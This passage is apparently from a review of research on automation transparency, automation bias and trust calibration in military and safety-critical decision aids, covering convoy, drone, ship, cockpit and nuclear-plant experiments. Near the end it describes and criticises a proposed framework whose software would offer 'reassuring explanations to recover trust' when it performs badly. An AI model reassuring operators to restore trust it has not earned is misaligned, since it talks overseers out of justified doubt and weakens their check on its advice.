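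Showing the program's reasoning raised the hit rate from 0.88 to 0.94 and cut the time for a correct decision from 18 seconds to 13.5. People who saw only the scores got fewer hits with the less reliable program, while those who saw the reasoning did equally well with either program. Transparency let them judge each recommendation by its contents instead of by the program's record.

Misuse did not improve in the same way. Participants who could see the working rejected 76 percent of the wrong advice from the less reliable program, but only 65 percent from the more reliable one. Those who used the more reliable program without seeing its working rejected 67 percent, so the extra information did not help them reject wrong advice. These rates are imprecise because a program that is reliable on 90 percent of 120 missions makes at most a dozen wrong recommendations. Still, they are what we would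 expect from the automation conundrum. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people looked less closely at the working of a program that was nearly always right, though they concede that they cannot tell from their data whether people skipped the information or read it and failed to understand it.

The recommendation may be part of the problem, since it gives people an answer before they have looked for one. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) by giving participants no, medium or high additional information about the vehicles, with or without a recommendation. Participants were worse at judging whether the system's information was accurate when they had a recommendation, which suggests that they scrutinised the information less.

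The other results count against software that provides analysis without a recommendation. Participants chose vehicles faster and more accurately with a recommendation than without one, and the additional information improved their choices significantly only when a recommendation came with it. Gegoff and colleagues had expected the opposite. People without a recommendation apparently studied the information harder but still got less out of it. Commanders therefore face a trade-off, because a recommendation improves the average decision but weakens the check on the information behind it.

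Other experiments found that transparency did not improve accuracy, or reduced it. The clearest loss was in *Effect of automation transparency in the management of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021). Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft report that greater transparency in that study increased automation bias, lowered the correct rejection rate and reduced sensitivity, which is the ability to distinguish good advice from bad. The reduced sensitivity is the most serious result, because in the other Australian experiments people who agreed more were also better at making that distinction. Shayne Loft worked on both this study and the later ones that found a benefit, so rivalry between laboratories cannot explain the difference. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) found that transparency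 did not make decisions more accurate and reduced how often participants checked the advice.

Results were less definite in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), where participants steered a simulated ship away from collisions with the help of an imperfect aid. In the first experiment, participants who read beforehand which features of the situation the aid used followed it more and performed better. In the second, participants with a transparent aid followed more of its wrong advice than the control group did (60.6 percent versus 51.3 percent), but the difference was not statistically significant and there were only eight such trials. Pharmer and colleagues also stress that participants did not follow the aid blindly, since they accepted 75.3 percent of its right advice and 56.6 percent of its wrong advice.

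Studies probably disagree in part because their displays showed different information. In the US Army's RoboLeader experiments on convoy routes, Barnes and colleagues report that short explanations of the adviser's reasoning reduced misuse, while superfluous information hurt performance. The fuller version in those experiments showed an ambiguous "1 hour" beside its fog warning. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed the first five experiments that varied the level of transparency and also found that showing reasoning generally helped, but that a further layer of information made performance worse in some of them.

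The source of the error may matter as much. Mercado and colleagues' agent was wrong because it lacked information that the participant had just received in an alert, and transparency greatly improved correct rejection in that case. The Recommender was wrong because of an error in its own calculation, which a student could find only by redoing part of it. No experiment described here has compared the two kinds of error directly. If the difference is real, showing the reasoning should help most when the operator has information that the software lacks. In the harbour, an operator who has just read the fog forecast will immediately understand why "Weather not used" matters. An operator who would have to recalculate Drone 1's fuel to find a mistake will probably accept the figure.

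### Licensed crews in a nuclear control room

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested transparency on licensed operating crews in three experiments with a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power station. Running such a plant is very different from the students' task of choosing between two vehicles.

The first two experiments dealt with automation of individual components, including controllers, interlocks (devices that block an action until conditions are safe), protection systems and small automatic programs. These devices act constantly and often invisibly, and an operator who doesn't know that an interlock is holding a valve shut may badly misjudge the state of the plant. Crews performed better when they could see what the devices were doing. Van de Merwe and colleagues also report faster responses to both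 minor and major system upsets with transparency at this level.

The third experiment tested automation that carried out the operating procedures itself, with dedicated displays showing what it was doing. This time the benefit did not appear, and Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about extending the principle from components to software agents.

Military planning software that ranks vehicles or drafts courses of action is much more like the procedure automation than like an interlock, so this result deserves more weight than a single experiment usually would. However, the third experiment changed both the type of automation and the type of display, and either could be responsible for the result. It also tested how people supervise a program at work, whereas the vehicle experiments test whether people accept a proposal. One plausible reading is that a symbol can fully convey a component's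 simple state ("valve held shut"), but no display can convey at a glance all of the history, plan and reasons of an agent working through a procedure.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft view the research on professionals more favourably. They cite several studies with experts, including the nuclear experiments and others on supervising automated driving and navigating ships, and judge that these generally support transparency. They also acknowledge that experts at work seldom face isolated proposals to accept or reject, and that transparency across a whole system can change people's roles with unexpected results.

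### Pooled results and recent replications

Individual experiments disagree, so reviews that combine them are useful. The National Academies cite Christopher Wickens and colleagues' review of 15 studies, which found significant support for using transparency to improve the poor performance of people who have lost track of what automation is doing. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens, along with two narrative reviews, as evidence that transparency can be associated with more accurate use of automation without longer decision times or a higher workload.

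Rajabiyazdi was less positive in *The Effects of Automation Transparency on Human Performance*, which appeared at the University of Toronto in the same year. After pooling ten studies, Rajabiyazdi could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average across comparable studies. This is weaker than a finding of no effect, because ten studies with different tasks and displays leave a wide margin of error, and the average effect could be positive but too uncertain to establish. Still, designers cannot count on a benefit from adding transparency to a new system.

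The newest experiments have mixed results. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), from the University of Western Australia, people again used advice more accurately with the fuller display. The researchers also tried to correct misplaced trust with a message telling participants to take their time and check the display carefully, but it neither improved accuracy nor added to the benefit of transparency. This suggests that lack of effort is not the main reason people accept wrong advice.

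Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) did not replicate the main result in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*. In two studies of vehicle missions, participants decided faster with the fuller display but no more accurately. The studies also let participants choose their level of transparency on some missions. The first study had 73 participants, enough for a 95 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size seen in the group's earlier work, so a small sample probably does not explain the failure to replicate. The design differed from the earlier work in ways that might matter. The two displays appeared in random order instead of in separate blocks, and each mission in the first study opened with six seconds in which participants could review the conditions. People who have already begun to form their own view may gain less from seeing the software's reasoning.

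Tatasciore and colleagues then combined the data from all their vehicle experiments to date, including the failures, and found that higher transparency still improved accuracy overall. This is good evidence for this task, which the group has run many times with similar displays, but it provides little evidence about other tasks.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026) is a meta-analysis of explainable AI (XAI), which gives people reasons for a machine-learning model's output. People with this support performed better than people with none, but only slightly better than people given AI advice without explanations. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true gain from explanations may be smaller than the average. Both this analysis and Rajabiyazdi's pool measures of task performance, which can improve even when people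 accept just as much wrong advice, as happened with the invented harbour operators.

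## Does transparency improve situation awareness, or overload the operator?

Supporters of transparency expect operators who see the software's reasoning to understand the situation better. Sceptics reply that every added line takes attention away from something else. Accuracy scores are not enough to test these claims, because an operator can accept the right plan without knowing what is going on. Researchers therefore need to measure situation awareness separately from decisions, and the two most common methods can produce different results.

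### Testing awareness and asking about it

In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988, the researcher freezes a simulation at a moment the participant cannot predict, hides the screen and asks questions about the situation. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues used it with US Army pilots in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (November 2025). The pilots had to give the current state of a set of warning lights (perception), say which tasks had been automated during the previous round (comprehension) and say how many seconds remained until the next workload prompt (projection). The software scored each answer between 0 and 1 by comparing it with the true state.

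The Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART) relies on people's own judgement. After the mission, they rate the demands on their attention, the attention they had available and their understanding of the situation, usually on seven-point scales. Researchers often combine the ratings into one score:

SART = understanding − (demand − supply)

Suppose two harbour operators face the fog. One has not noticed the forecast, finds the morning easy, and rates understanding 6, demand 2 and supply 5, for a SART score of 9. The other has seen the forecast, is hurrying to find another vehicle, and rates understanding 5, demand 6 and supply 5, for a score of 4. Yet the second operator would score higher on a SAGAT question about visibility at 14:06. The ratings are invented, but they show why van de Merwe and colleagues suspect that SART measures confidence in one's awareness more than awareness itself.

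SAGAT has weaknesses too. It tests only the facts that researchers thought to ask about, and a better score may mean only that the new display contained the answers. Asking operators when the next workload prompt is due is also a poorer test of foresight than asking where an unidentified boat will go. SART works in a live exercise, which cannot be paused for SAGAT's questions.

### Seventeen experiments

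Van de Merwe and colleagues searched three databases and kept 17 experiments on transparency, about half of them military. Of the nine that measured situation awareness, five found an improvement on at least one measure, four found no effect and none found a decline.

Only two of the 17 experiments showed an increase in mental workload, so the review gives little support to the fear that transparency generally overloads operators. But it doesn't rule out overload. The experiments had between 10 and 176 participants, and 12 used students or other people with no expertise in the task. The reviewers also couldn't pool the statistics because they were too unevenly reported.

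The results depended on what people had to do:

| The person's task | Experiments | Situation awareness | Workload | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the software's proposals | 6 | Measured once, with mixed results | No change | Mostly better |
| Supervise and step in when needed | 5 | Moderately better | Mostly lower | Mostly better |
| Only monitor | 6 | Unclear | Unclear | Rarely measured |

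The top row applies to a staff officer who receives a recommended course of action, and its evidence on awareness comes from a single experiment. Roth, Schulte and colleagues (2020) studied a helicopter working with drones. Participants checked an agent's mission plans for constraint violations. The fuller displays added symbols for the agent's reasons (such as the event that justified its intervention), projected outcomes and uncertainty. With these displays, SAGAT scores improved and participants evaluated the plans faster, but SART scores did not change. The review would have recorded no effect on awareness if the researchers had used only SART.

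The choice of measure could also have exaggerated a benefit. In Skraaning and Jamieson's second nuclear experiment, crews rated their own situation awareness higher on SART when they heard what equipment had failed and why. In the first experiment, where the feedback left out the reason, the ratings did not change. Because SART relies on self-ratings, the crews may have become better informed, more confident or both.

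The clearest benefits in supervision came from concrete information about drones. People who saw a drone's previous, present or projected flight path had better awareness and a lower workload. A plain message about what the drone could still do on its own also helped. By contrast, when a robot reported "I see an obstacle on the right, so I am turning left", adding that the turn was meant to avoid a collision had no benefit. Participants could presumably have guessed that, and the longer messages raised their reported workload, apparently because there was more to read.

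Skraaning and Jamieson's third experiment provides the strongest sign of overload in the review. Crews with separate displays for the agent running the plant's start-up detected fewer plant deviations and checked less information than crews without them. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators could not watch the plant and the agent at once, and that the displays drew their attention away from the plant. The crews did not report a higher workload, so asking operators whether they feel overloaded may not reveal this problem.

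### Watching a robotic squad member

Three of the monitoring experiments used the robotic mule, known as the Autonomous Squad Member. Participants followed it on a video feed, read its display and looked for threats nearby. They could not direct the robot.

In one experiment, adding hazards, constraints and uncertainty to a display improved comprehension and projection. Participants' fixations on the display were also longer, which the reviewers interpret as extra processing. In another experiment, offering participants the factors behind the robot's basic explanations did not improve awareness. The third experiment also found no benefit.

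Looking longer at a robot's display could do harm if it leaves people less time to watch the street. One of the squad experiments measured how accurately people detected targets around the robot and found that transparency had little effect. Because participants couldn't intervene, these results don't show whether better awareness would have led them to correct the robot in time.

### Convoys, reasons and the age of a report

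*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) tested awareness and decisions together in two experiments with the convoy adviser RoboLeader. Each experiment had 60 participants, whose average age was about 21. They guided a crewed vehicle, a drone and an uncrewed ground vehicle through a simulated city while looking for threats on camera feeds and reading messages from command. Over three half-hour missions, RoboLeader suggested 18 detours, of which 12 were right and 6 wrong. A detour was wrong when command had reported that the danger on the original route was gone, so participants always had the information they needed to reject it.

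One group of 20 people saw only the suggestion. The second group also saw the reason for it, such as a possible roadside bomb. The third group saw the reason and the age of the report behind it. In the first experiment, the map showed hazards only on the original route. In the second experiment, it showed hazards on both routes, and RoboLeader's explanations listed these hazards and the weight given to each.

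| Average per person | Wrong advice accepted, of 6 (hazards on one route) | Right advice rejected, of 12 (hazards on one route) | Wrong advice accepted, of 6 (hazards on both) | Right advice rejected, of 12 (hazards on both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reason | 3.25 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 3.75 |
| Reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 3.80 |
| Reason and age of report | 2.65 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 3.10 |

When hazards were shown on one route, giving the reason for the advice cut acceptance of wrong advice by about two-thirds, but adding the report's age undid most of that gain. Wright and colleagues call this acceptance complacent behaviour. That may be too harsh for the first experiment, because they had told participants that the alternative route was at least as safe as the original, so an unnecessary detour may have seemed harmless. But all three groups received the same instruction, so it does not explain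 the differences between them.

A heavier workload also does not explain why the third group did worse. Its overall workload ratings did not differ significantly from the other groups', and its ratings of time pressure averaged 46 out of 100, compared with 62 in the group that saw only the reason. Wright and colleagues mention both information overload and ambiguity, but their workload figures fit better with the ambiguity of a bare "1 hour".

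The group that saw the report's age had the best perception and projection scores, even though it accepted more than twice as much wrong advice as the group that saw only the reason. Messages from "command" tested participants' awareness with questions during the missions, without freezing the simulation. Across the groups in the order of the table, perception scores averaged 1.35, 0.10 and 3.85, and projection scores averaged 1.90, 3.85 and 6.15, on scales where scores could fall below zero. Comprehension did not differ significantly. Wright and colleagues think the group that saw the report's age had better perception because it neglected the route decisions to watch the surroundings. Good general awareness does little to protect operators from wrong advice if they miss the fact that makes it wrong.

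Among people who saw no reasons, showing hazards on both routes instead of one reduced average acceptance of wrong advice from 3.25 to 1.00 but raised average rejection of right advice from 0.85 to 3.75. Applying the formulas of signal detection theory to these averages gives a sensitivity of about 1.4 with hazards on one route and 1.5 with hazards on both, while bias moves from about −0.8 to +0.2. Showing hazards on both routes therefore mostly made these people more willing to reject advice, and hardly improved their ability to tell good advice from bad.

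Among people who saw the reason, sensitivity fell from about 2.2 to 1.5, and the average decision took 12.5 seconds instead of 7.5. Wright and colleagues attribute such errors mainly to the difficulty of combining so much information. These results look more like overload than anything in the first experiment. However, the comparison is between two separate groups of volunteers. The explanations also became longer when the map became fuller, so either change could be responsible.

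Both experiments also put participants under less time pressure than a real convoy would, because the simulation paused once they acknowledged a suggestion and stayed paused until they decided. Those five extra seconds would matter more to a commander whose vehicles keep moving.

### Pilots and automation that takes over tasks

In a US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory study, Vogl and colleagues tested 24 trained Army aviators, who averaged about 2,590 flight hours, in a more hurried setting. In four ten-minute sessions on a desktop simulator, each pilot watched warning lights, tuned radios, kept a moving circle on a target and managed fuel. Automation could take over any of these tasks when a computer model estimated that the pilot's workload was too high, and return them when the model estimated that the workload was too low.

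The researchers varied two things. A "transparent" display added a panel with the estimated workload, the thresholds for switching and some control over how the automation decided, while an "opaque" one showed only the switches for each task. In a "voluntary" handoff the system suggested a switch and the pilot decided, while in a "forced" handoff the system made the switch itself. The SAGAT scores were as follows:

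| | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

Vogl and colleagues conclude that opaque displays improved both comprehension and projection, and they recommend opaque displays with voluntary handoffs as the default for demanding flights. The comprehension scores support this conclusion, but the projection scores contradict it, with much higher averages for the transparent display.

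Their conclusion that transparency increased workload has a similar problem. It rests largely on two performance measures, multitasking efficiency and monitoring of the warning lights, whose signs the researchers reversed so that higher values would mean more workload. With the signs restored, the published averages show that pilots multitasked and monitored the lights better with the transparent display. The pilots' own workload ratings, pupil size and heart measurements did not differ significantly between displays. Either the published averages or the conclusions contain an error, and until someone corrects it, the study is weak evidence for hiding the automation's reasoning from pilots.

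The finding on handoffs is more secure. Comprehension was better with voluntary handoffs on both displays, and this was the largest effect on any SAGAT score. Part of this effect may come from the questions, since a pilot who has just decided to automate the radio will easily remember that it was automated. Perception was slightly worse with voluntary handoffs, perhaps because considering each suggestion took attention from the instruments. As in the helicopter experiment, direct questions revealed differences that did not appear in the pilots' own ratings. All three SAGAT scores changed with the display, the type of handoff or both, but none of the three SART ratings changed significantly with either.

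### Before, during or after the mission

These results bear on a dispute about when operators should learn how the software reasons. Endsley favours a display they can use during the mission, because the situation they need to be aware of keeps changing. The human-factors researcher Christopher Miller objects that automation saves little work if people must follow everything it does and why. Miller would have operators learn much of what they need in planning and briefings before the mission, and in reviews after it.

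The case for displaying information is stronger when the important fact arises during the mission and the operator has time to act on it. No briefing could have told the RoboLeader participants which dangers had already passed. A drone's projected path likewise changes during the mission, and showing it improved awareness without adding to workload. Miller's objection is also weaker for a staff with hours to decide.

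Briefings suit facts that don't change between missions, especially when operators have only seconds to decide. Pharmer and colleagues' ship experiment supports this, since people who read beforehand which features the aid used performed better. Reviews let a team examine a mistake without neglecting a live task, but they can only improve later missions.

Preparation also has limits. The RoboLeader participants trained for about an hour and a half and had to score 90 percent on a test before starting, yet the age of a report still seems to have confused them. None of the experiments described here compared a group briefed on the software's reasoning with a group shown the same reasoning on screen, so the dispute remains largely untested.

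The harbour ranking shows why a team may need both a briefing and a display. The briefing can teach operators that the software never considers weather, while the display should show that fog will reach the channel at 14:03. An operator who learned about the software's limitation two months ago, and has had no reason to think of it since, may read the forecast without connecting it to the ranking. Repeating "Weather not used" beside the recommendation on a foggy day would add only a few words to read, far fewer than a permanent panel of everything the software considers.

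## How does transparency change trust?

An operator who reads "Weather not used" on a foggy morning ought to trust the ranking less until the fog lifts, and then trust it as before. But people's trust often doesn't change this way. It can rise when a display tells them nothing new, fall sharply after one mistake, or stay the same while they change how they use the advice.

### The grounds of trust

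Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review that later researchers have built on, describe three kinds of information that people use when they decide how far to trust a machine:

- Performance is what the automation does, including its past record. The harbour ranking has chosen a suitable vehicle on most days.
- Process is how it works, and whether its method suits the situation. Ranking by time, distance and fuel suits a clear day.
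- Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it for that. If the designers wanted to get a vehicle to a fire quickly, an operator who uses the ranking to identify fishing boats discreetly has gone beyond its purpose.

Displays of reasoning mostly supply information about process. This can make trust more durable, because trust that rests on a single basis is easily lost. An operator who knows only that the ranking has been right for two months has no other reason to trust it after a bad day. If the operator knows that it failed because of bad weather, they can keep using it in clear weather. Lee and See cite experiments in which people kept relying on automation with a fault they knew about, and others in which a small, unpredictable fault damaged trust more than a large, constant one.

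In their account, good trust needs resolution and specificity as well as the right average level. Resolution means that trust changes enough when the system's capability changes. Specificity means that trust is matched to the particular function and moment. Someone whose trust in a 90 percent reliable ranking stays at 90 percent every day of the year has the right average but no specificity in time, and will trust the ranking too much in fog, when it is less reliable.

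Specificity also matters when one person supervises several machines. In the "pull-down effect", one unreliable drone lowers an operator's trust in the whole group. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports a study in which experienced fighter pilots could tell the reliable drones from the unreliable ones, which suggests the effect is avoidable.

### How an explanation can raise trust without informing anyone

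According to Lee and See, people take in this information through analysis, analogy and feeling. They use analysis when they work out what the system can do from what they know about it. They use analogy when they put the system in a familiar category and trust it as they trust other members of that category, much as people trust an unfamiliar engineer because of the training and rules behind the title. They also respond with feeling to whether the system has met or violated their expectations. Lee and See think feeling affects analysis more than the reverse.

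An explanation can therefore increase trust in a way its designer did not intend. For example, the harbour display might change from "Drone 1 recommended" to "Following assessment of the operational picture, Drone 1 offers the most effective response to the developing contact." The longer sentence adds no facts, but it sounds like a competent staff officer, so it invites the trust an operator would give such an officer, and its assured tone may be comforting. It would read the same if the software had overlooked the fog. An explanation helps operators judge advice only if, combined with what they already know, it makes wrong advice look different from right advice. The message "Weather not used" does this for anyone who has seen the forecast.

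Lee and See collected evidence that a system's appearance can affect trust. People trusted and relied more on a system that pointed out possible targets when its images were more realistic, and pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. Rumours can also affect how people respond to a system. People respond more slowly to warnings from a system that gives false alarms, but in one experiment a rumour that understated the false alarm rate counteracted the slowing.

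Designers can use appearance to show how reliable information is, which polished wording doesn't do. In another experiment that Lee and See describe, participants gave more weight to reliable sources when researchers displayed information from those sources at a different brightness from the rest. Lee and See's first recommendation to designers is to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. They also suggest that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be better if people can understand it well enough to know when to use it.

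### When is it reasonable to accept advice unchecked?

"Appropriate" needs a definition, and a short calculation supplies one. Let p be the chance that a recommendation is right. Let W be the cost of accepting a wrong recommendation and R the cost of rejecting a right one. Accepting without checking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W, and rejecting has an expected cost of p × R. Accepting is cheaper when

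p > W ÷ (W + R)

If accepting a wrong recommendation is as harmful as rejecting a right one, the threshold for accepting a recommendation is a 50 percent chance that it is right. If accepting a wrong one is 20 times as harmful, the threshold is 20 ÷ 21, or about 95 percent, so a system that is right 90 percent of the time is below the threshold. The table shows what happens over 100 of that system's recommendations.

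| Policy | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 10 | 0 | 200 |
| Reject everything | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Check everything, catching 65% of errors | 3.5 | 0 | 70, plus the cost of checking |

Gegoff and colleagues measured the 65 percent figure among people who could see how a program reached its recommendations, when the program was reliable on 90 percent of missions. Checking that well is much better than accepting every recommendation. But it is better than rejecting every recommendation only if the loss from each check is less than a fifth of the loss from rejecting one right recommendation. When accepting a wrong recommendation is much worse than rejecting a right one, and checks miss many errors, even a program that is right nine times out of ten adds little value.

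How reliable advice must be before people should follow it depends on what the advice is for. If the advice is to take cover, ignoring a true alarm might do 20 times as much harm as obeying a false one. People should then take cover even if the alarm has only a 5 percent chance of being true, which means obeying a warning system that is usually wrong. A commander therefore has to decide how harmful each error would be, which no display can determine, before anyone can decide how much trust is appropriate.

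The p in the formula is the chance that the system is right in the case at hand, which can differ from its overall reliability. Suppose the harbour ranking is right 98 percent of the time on clear days, which make up five-sixths of the year, and 50 percent of the time in fog. Its overall reliability is 90 percent. At costs of 20 and 1, the operator should accept the ranking unchecked on clear days and check it in fog. An operator who used the 90 percent average would check it every day.

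The confidence graph in McGuirl and Sarter's icing experiment showed pilots an estimate for the current case, and pilots who had it calibrated their trust better. Such information is worth having when it moves p, the probability that the advice is right, across the threshold for accepting that advice. A low reading did this for the pilots if wrongly accepting advice and wrongly rejecting it were equally harmful. The 2024 vehicle experiment used two confidence labels, which stood for 90 and 60 percent. Both justify acceptance if the two errors are equally harmful, but neither does if wrongly accepting is 20 times as harmful as wrongly rejecting.

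An earlier icing experiment shows how accepting an aid's output unchecked can harm performance. Nine pilots flew simulated approaches without an aid, nine with a display of the icing status, and nine with a display that gave commands. Both aids improved the pilots' handling of the ice when the information was accurate, but when it was inaccurate, pilots with either aid did worse than those without one, particularly with the command display.

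### Trust from a good record and trust from visible reasoning

People can come to trust a system because it is often right or because they can see its reasoning. *The reliability and transparency bases of trust in human-swarm interaction* (Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass, 2020) compared these two sources of trust with 32 people who supervised a simulated swarm of drones. The swarm's advice was right 70 or 90 percent of the time, and participants received it with or without information about the reasons for it.

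People who trusted the swarm more tended to rely on it more and respond faster, whether their trust rested on its reliability or its transparency. But those whose trust rested more on reliability tended to reject fewer of its wrong recommendations, while those whose trust rested more on transparency tended to reject more. One likely reason is that a good record gives people grounds to stop checking, whereas they have to look at visible reasoning to benefit from it. These are correlations in a small group, so more careful people may just have made more use of the reasoning.

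Earlier studies had given contradictory results on whether a system's reliability affects people's reliance on it through trust. In a companion experiment, *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions*, the same three researchers found that it does. People trusted a more reliable swarm more and then accepted more of its advice, both right and wrong.

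Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, which had six times as many participants as the first swarm study, only partly supports these findings. Reliability again raised trust, from an average of 2.30 to 3.14 on a five-point scale, but showing the program's working did not change rated trust or participants' confidence in their correct decisions. People with the fuller display still accepted more correct advice, decided faster and reported a lower workload, so their reliance improved without any change in the trust that was supposed to drive it.

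Differences in the displays compared may partly explain the disagreement. Hussein and colleagues compared some transparency with none. Gegoff and colleagues' plainer display already showed the program's calculated scores, so the fuller one had less to add. Two other experiments also produced different results. Gegoff and colleagues summarise one with the robotic squad member, in which trust rose with reliability but not with transparency. Eloy, Doherty and colleagues (2022), in *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust*, found that both affected trust. Reliability affected trust in all four experiments, but transparency did so in only two.

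Eloy and colleagues' experiment is unusual because it involved teams. Nineteen pairs of students worked with a software agent, using records of past crimes to decide where to place police resources on a map of Denver. Each teammate had data that the others lacked. When the agent communicated less, the two students also trusted each other less and the team became less cohesive. If that holds in a command post, an opaque system could damage relations between the officers who share it, an effect that researchers cannot observe in experiments with one operator.

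### Trust after a mistake

Trust usually falls after an error and then recovers gradually if the fault doesn't recur. Lee and See describe trust as having inertia. They also find that a system's worst behaviour affects trust more than its average behaviour, and that a poor start does lasting damage to trust even if reliability later improves. A useful system can therefore remain distrusted, because people who have stopped using it no longer see when it is right.

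*Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* (Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt, 2022) tested two ways of limiting the damage to trust when an agent gives wrong advice. In the study, 64 civilians and 65 members of the military watched first-person videos of searches through two abandoned buildings. A small drone scouted ahead and gave one piece of advice on each floor. On the second floor, it reported that the way was clear, but the video then showed a thief or a smoking bomb that failed to explode.

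In one building the drone gave a figure with its advice, such as "70% certainty", and in the other it gave none. Half the participants also heard an apology after the error. It named the cause, for instance a faulty signal from the infrared camera, and added "I am sorry this put you in danger." Participants rated their trust three times on a six-point scale:

| Average trust | Before the error | After the error | After the next advice |
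|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians | 4.45 | 2.73 | 3.29 |
| Military | 4.19 | 2.71 | 3.43 |

Civilian and military participants both trusted the drone more when it stated its uncertainty, by about 0.2 to 0.3 points on average. Among civilians, trust also fell less after the error when the drone stated its uncertainty, and the apology increased the recovery in trust from 0.34 points to 0.80. Neither effect was statistically significant in the military group. In a debriefing, some military participants explained that colleagues would admit to being wrong or misjudging a situation, but would rarely use the words "I am sorry".

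That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for a real difference between soldiers and civilians is thin. Kox and colleagues analysed the groups separately, and effects of similar size can be significant in one sample and narrowly miss significance in another. The military group was also all male and somewhat older. Since every apology combined regret with an explanation, the experiment can't show which part worked on the civilians.

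Of the two remedies, only stating uncertainty justifies a smaller loss of trust after an error. A drone that reports "70% certainty" should be wrong three times in ten, so one error is weak evidence against it. A faulty infrared camera is a reason to expect more errors until someone repairs it, yet the civilians who learned of the faulty sensor ended up trusting the drone more than those who were told nothing. A viewer who thought walking into a bomb was 20 times as bad as needless caution should still have moved carefully at 70% certainty. The participants only watched and rated, so it is unknown whether they would have done so.

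### Automation bias across countries and among cadets

People have attitudes toward AI before they see any display. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a preregistered survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries to learn who would follow an algorithm too readily and who would avoid it. Respondents worked on a hypothetical military identification task with help from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and the survey described that helper as highly competent or less so.

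Knowledge of AI made a large difference. People with the least experience were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty, general trust in AI and how the adviser was described also mattered.

A short briefing might increase automation bias if it turns a wary novice into someone who knows a little. The survey can't confirm this because it compared different people rather than following the same people as they learned. It is also limited as evidence about military command teams, since most respondents were not soldiers, nothing depended on their answers, and they judged an adviser from a description instead of working with it for months.

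A May 2025 survey of 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point addresses the first of these limits. It used the same kind of task and compared the cadets with 702 of the earlier respondents who were similar in age and education. Horowitz told Defense One in May 2026 that the results suggest training could reduce automation bias in military personnel, but added that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the military as a whole. The academy also selects its cadets, and they were not randomly assigned to training, so they may have differed from the public before they arrived.

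How often people accept wrong automated advice varies so much with the task, the display and the ease of spotting an error that no single range is a safe guide to what a command staff would do. Gegoff and colleagues' participants accepted 24 to 35 percent of wrong advice, and those in the ship experiment accepted 57 percent. Some commentary nevertheless gives the impression that researchers have established how strong automation bias is. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, write that people in high-stakes settings accept automated recommendations 60 to 80 percent of the time, even when the recommendations are demonstrably wrong.

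### Is trust the right target?

The US military wants AI systems to be "trusted partners" to their operators. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021), in *Trusted Partners*, found that few of the military's research programmes on autonomy or AI study trust directly. Most of the programmes try to build trust into the system through features such as transparency and reliability. Critics of this aim argue that researchers should drop trust as a target and measure reliance and outcomes instead.

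Trust ratings can be a poor guide to how people use automation. In Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, reliance improved but trust did not change, so a designer who looked only at the trust ratings would have concluded that the fuller display was useless. Lee and See cite a study in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones, yet were more likely to reject the automated aids' help. A trusting disposition doesn't necessarily imply carelessness, either. In another study they cite, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4 percent of automation failures, compared with 18.7 percent for low scorers.

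The ratings are also hard to interpret. Konaev and colleagues note that researchers measure trust using questionnaires, brain activity, facial expressions and people's willingness to follow advice. One common questionnaire, from 2000, treats trust and distrust as separate factors, while another, from 2017, is based on Lee and See's categories of performance, process and purpose. When researchers reanalysed data from earlier experiments, scores on the two were only weakly related. In Gegoff and colleagues' data, trust ratings correlated closely with ratings of the program's usability, so they may partly measure whether people liked using it.

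Treating trust as the goal can also lead to bad designs. *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues, 2025) proposes software that estimates an operator's trust from brain activity, heartbeat and eye movements and adapts its explanations accordingly. The aim is for trust to match the system's performance, but when the AI system is performing badly, one rule calls for "corrective, fallback or reassuring explanations to recover trust", reinforced with indicators of confidence. A correction or a fallback would help the harbour operator in fog, but reassurance would talk the operator out of a justified doubt. The framework has not been tested in an experiment, so nobody knows how often that would happen.

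Eloy and colleagues showed that it is feasible to predict from 15 seconds of brain data whether someone is about to trust the agent. Even with better sensors, this method would not determine whether the person should trust it.

Trust is still worth considering because reliance is hard to score in some situations. In an experiment, the researchers know which advice is right. During an operation, often nobody does, and a good decision may turn out badly through bad luck. Most experiments also require people to use the system, whereas a staff that distrusts its software can leave it switched off, and then there is no reliance to measure. Trust also partly predicts reliance. Lee and See report a model, in which trust changes gradually, that accounted for 60 to 86 percent of the variance in operators' reliance on automatic controllers.

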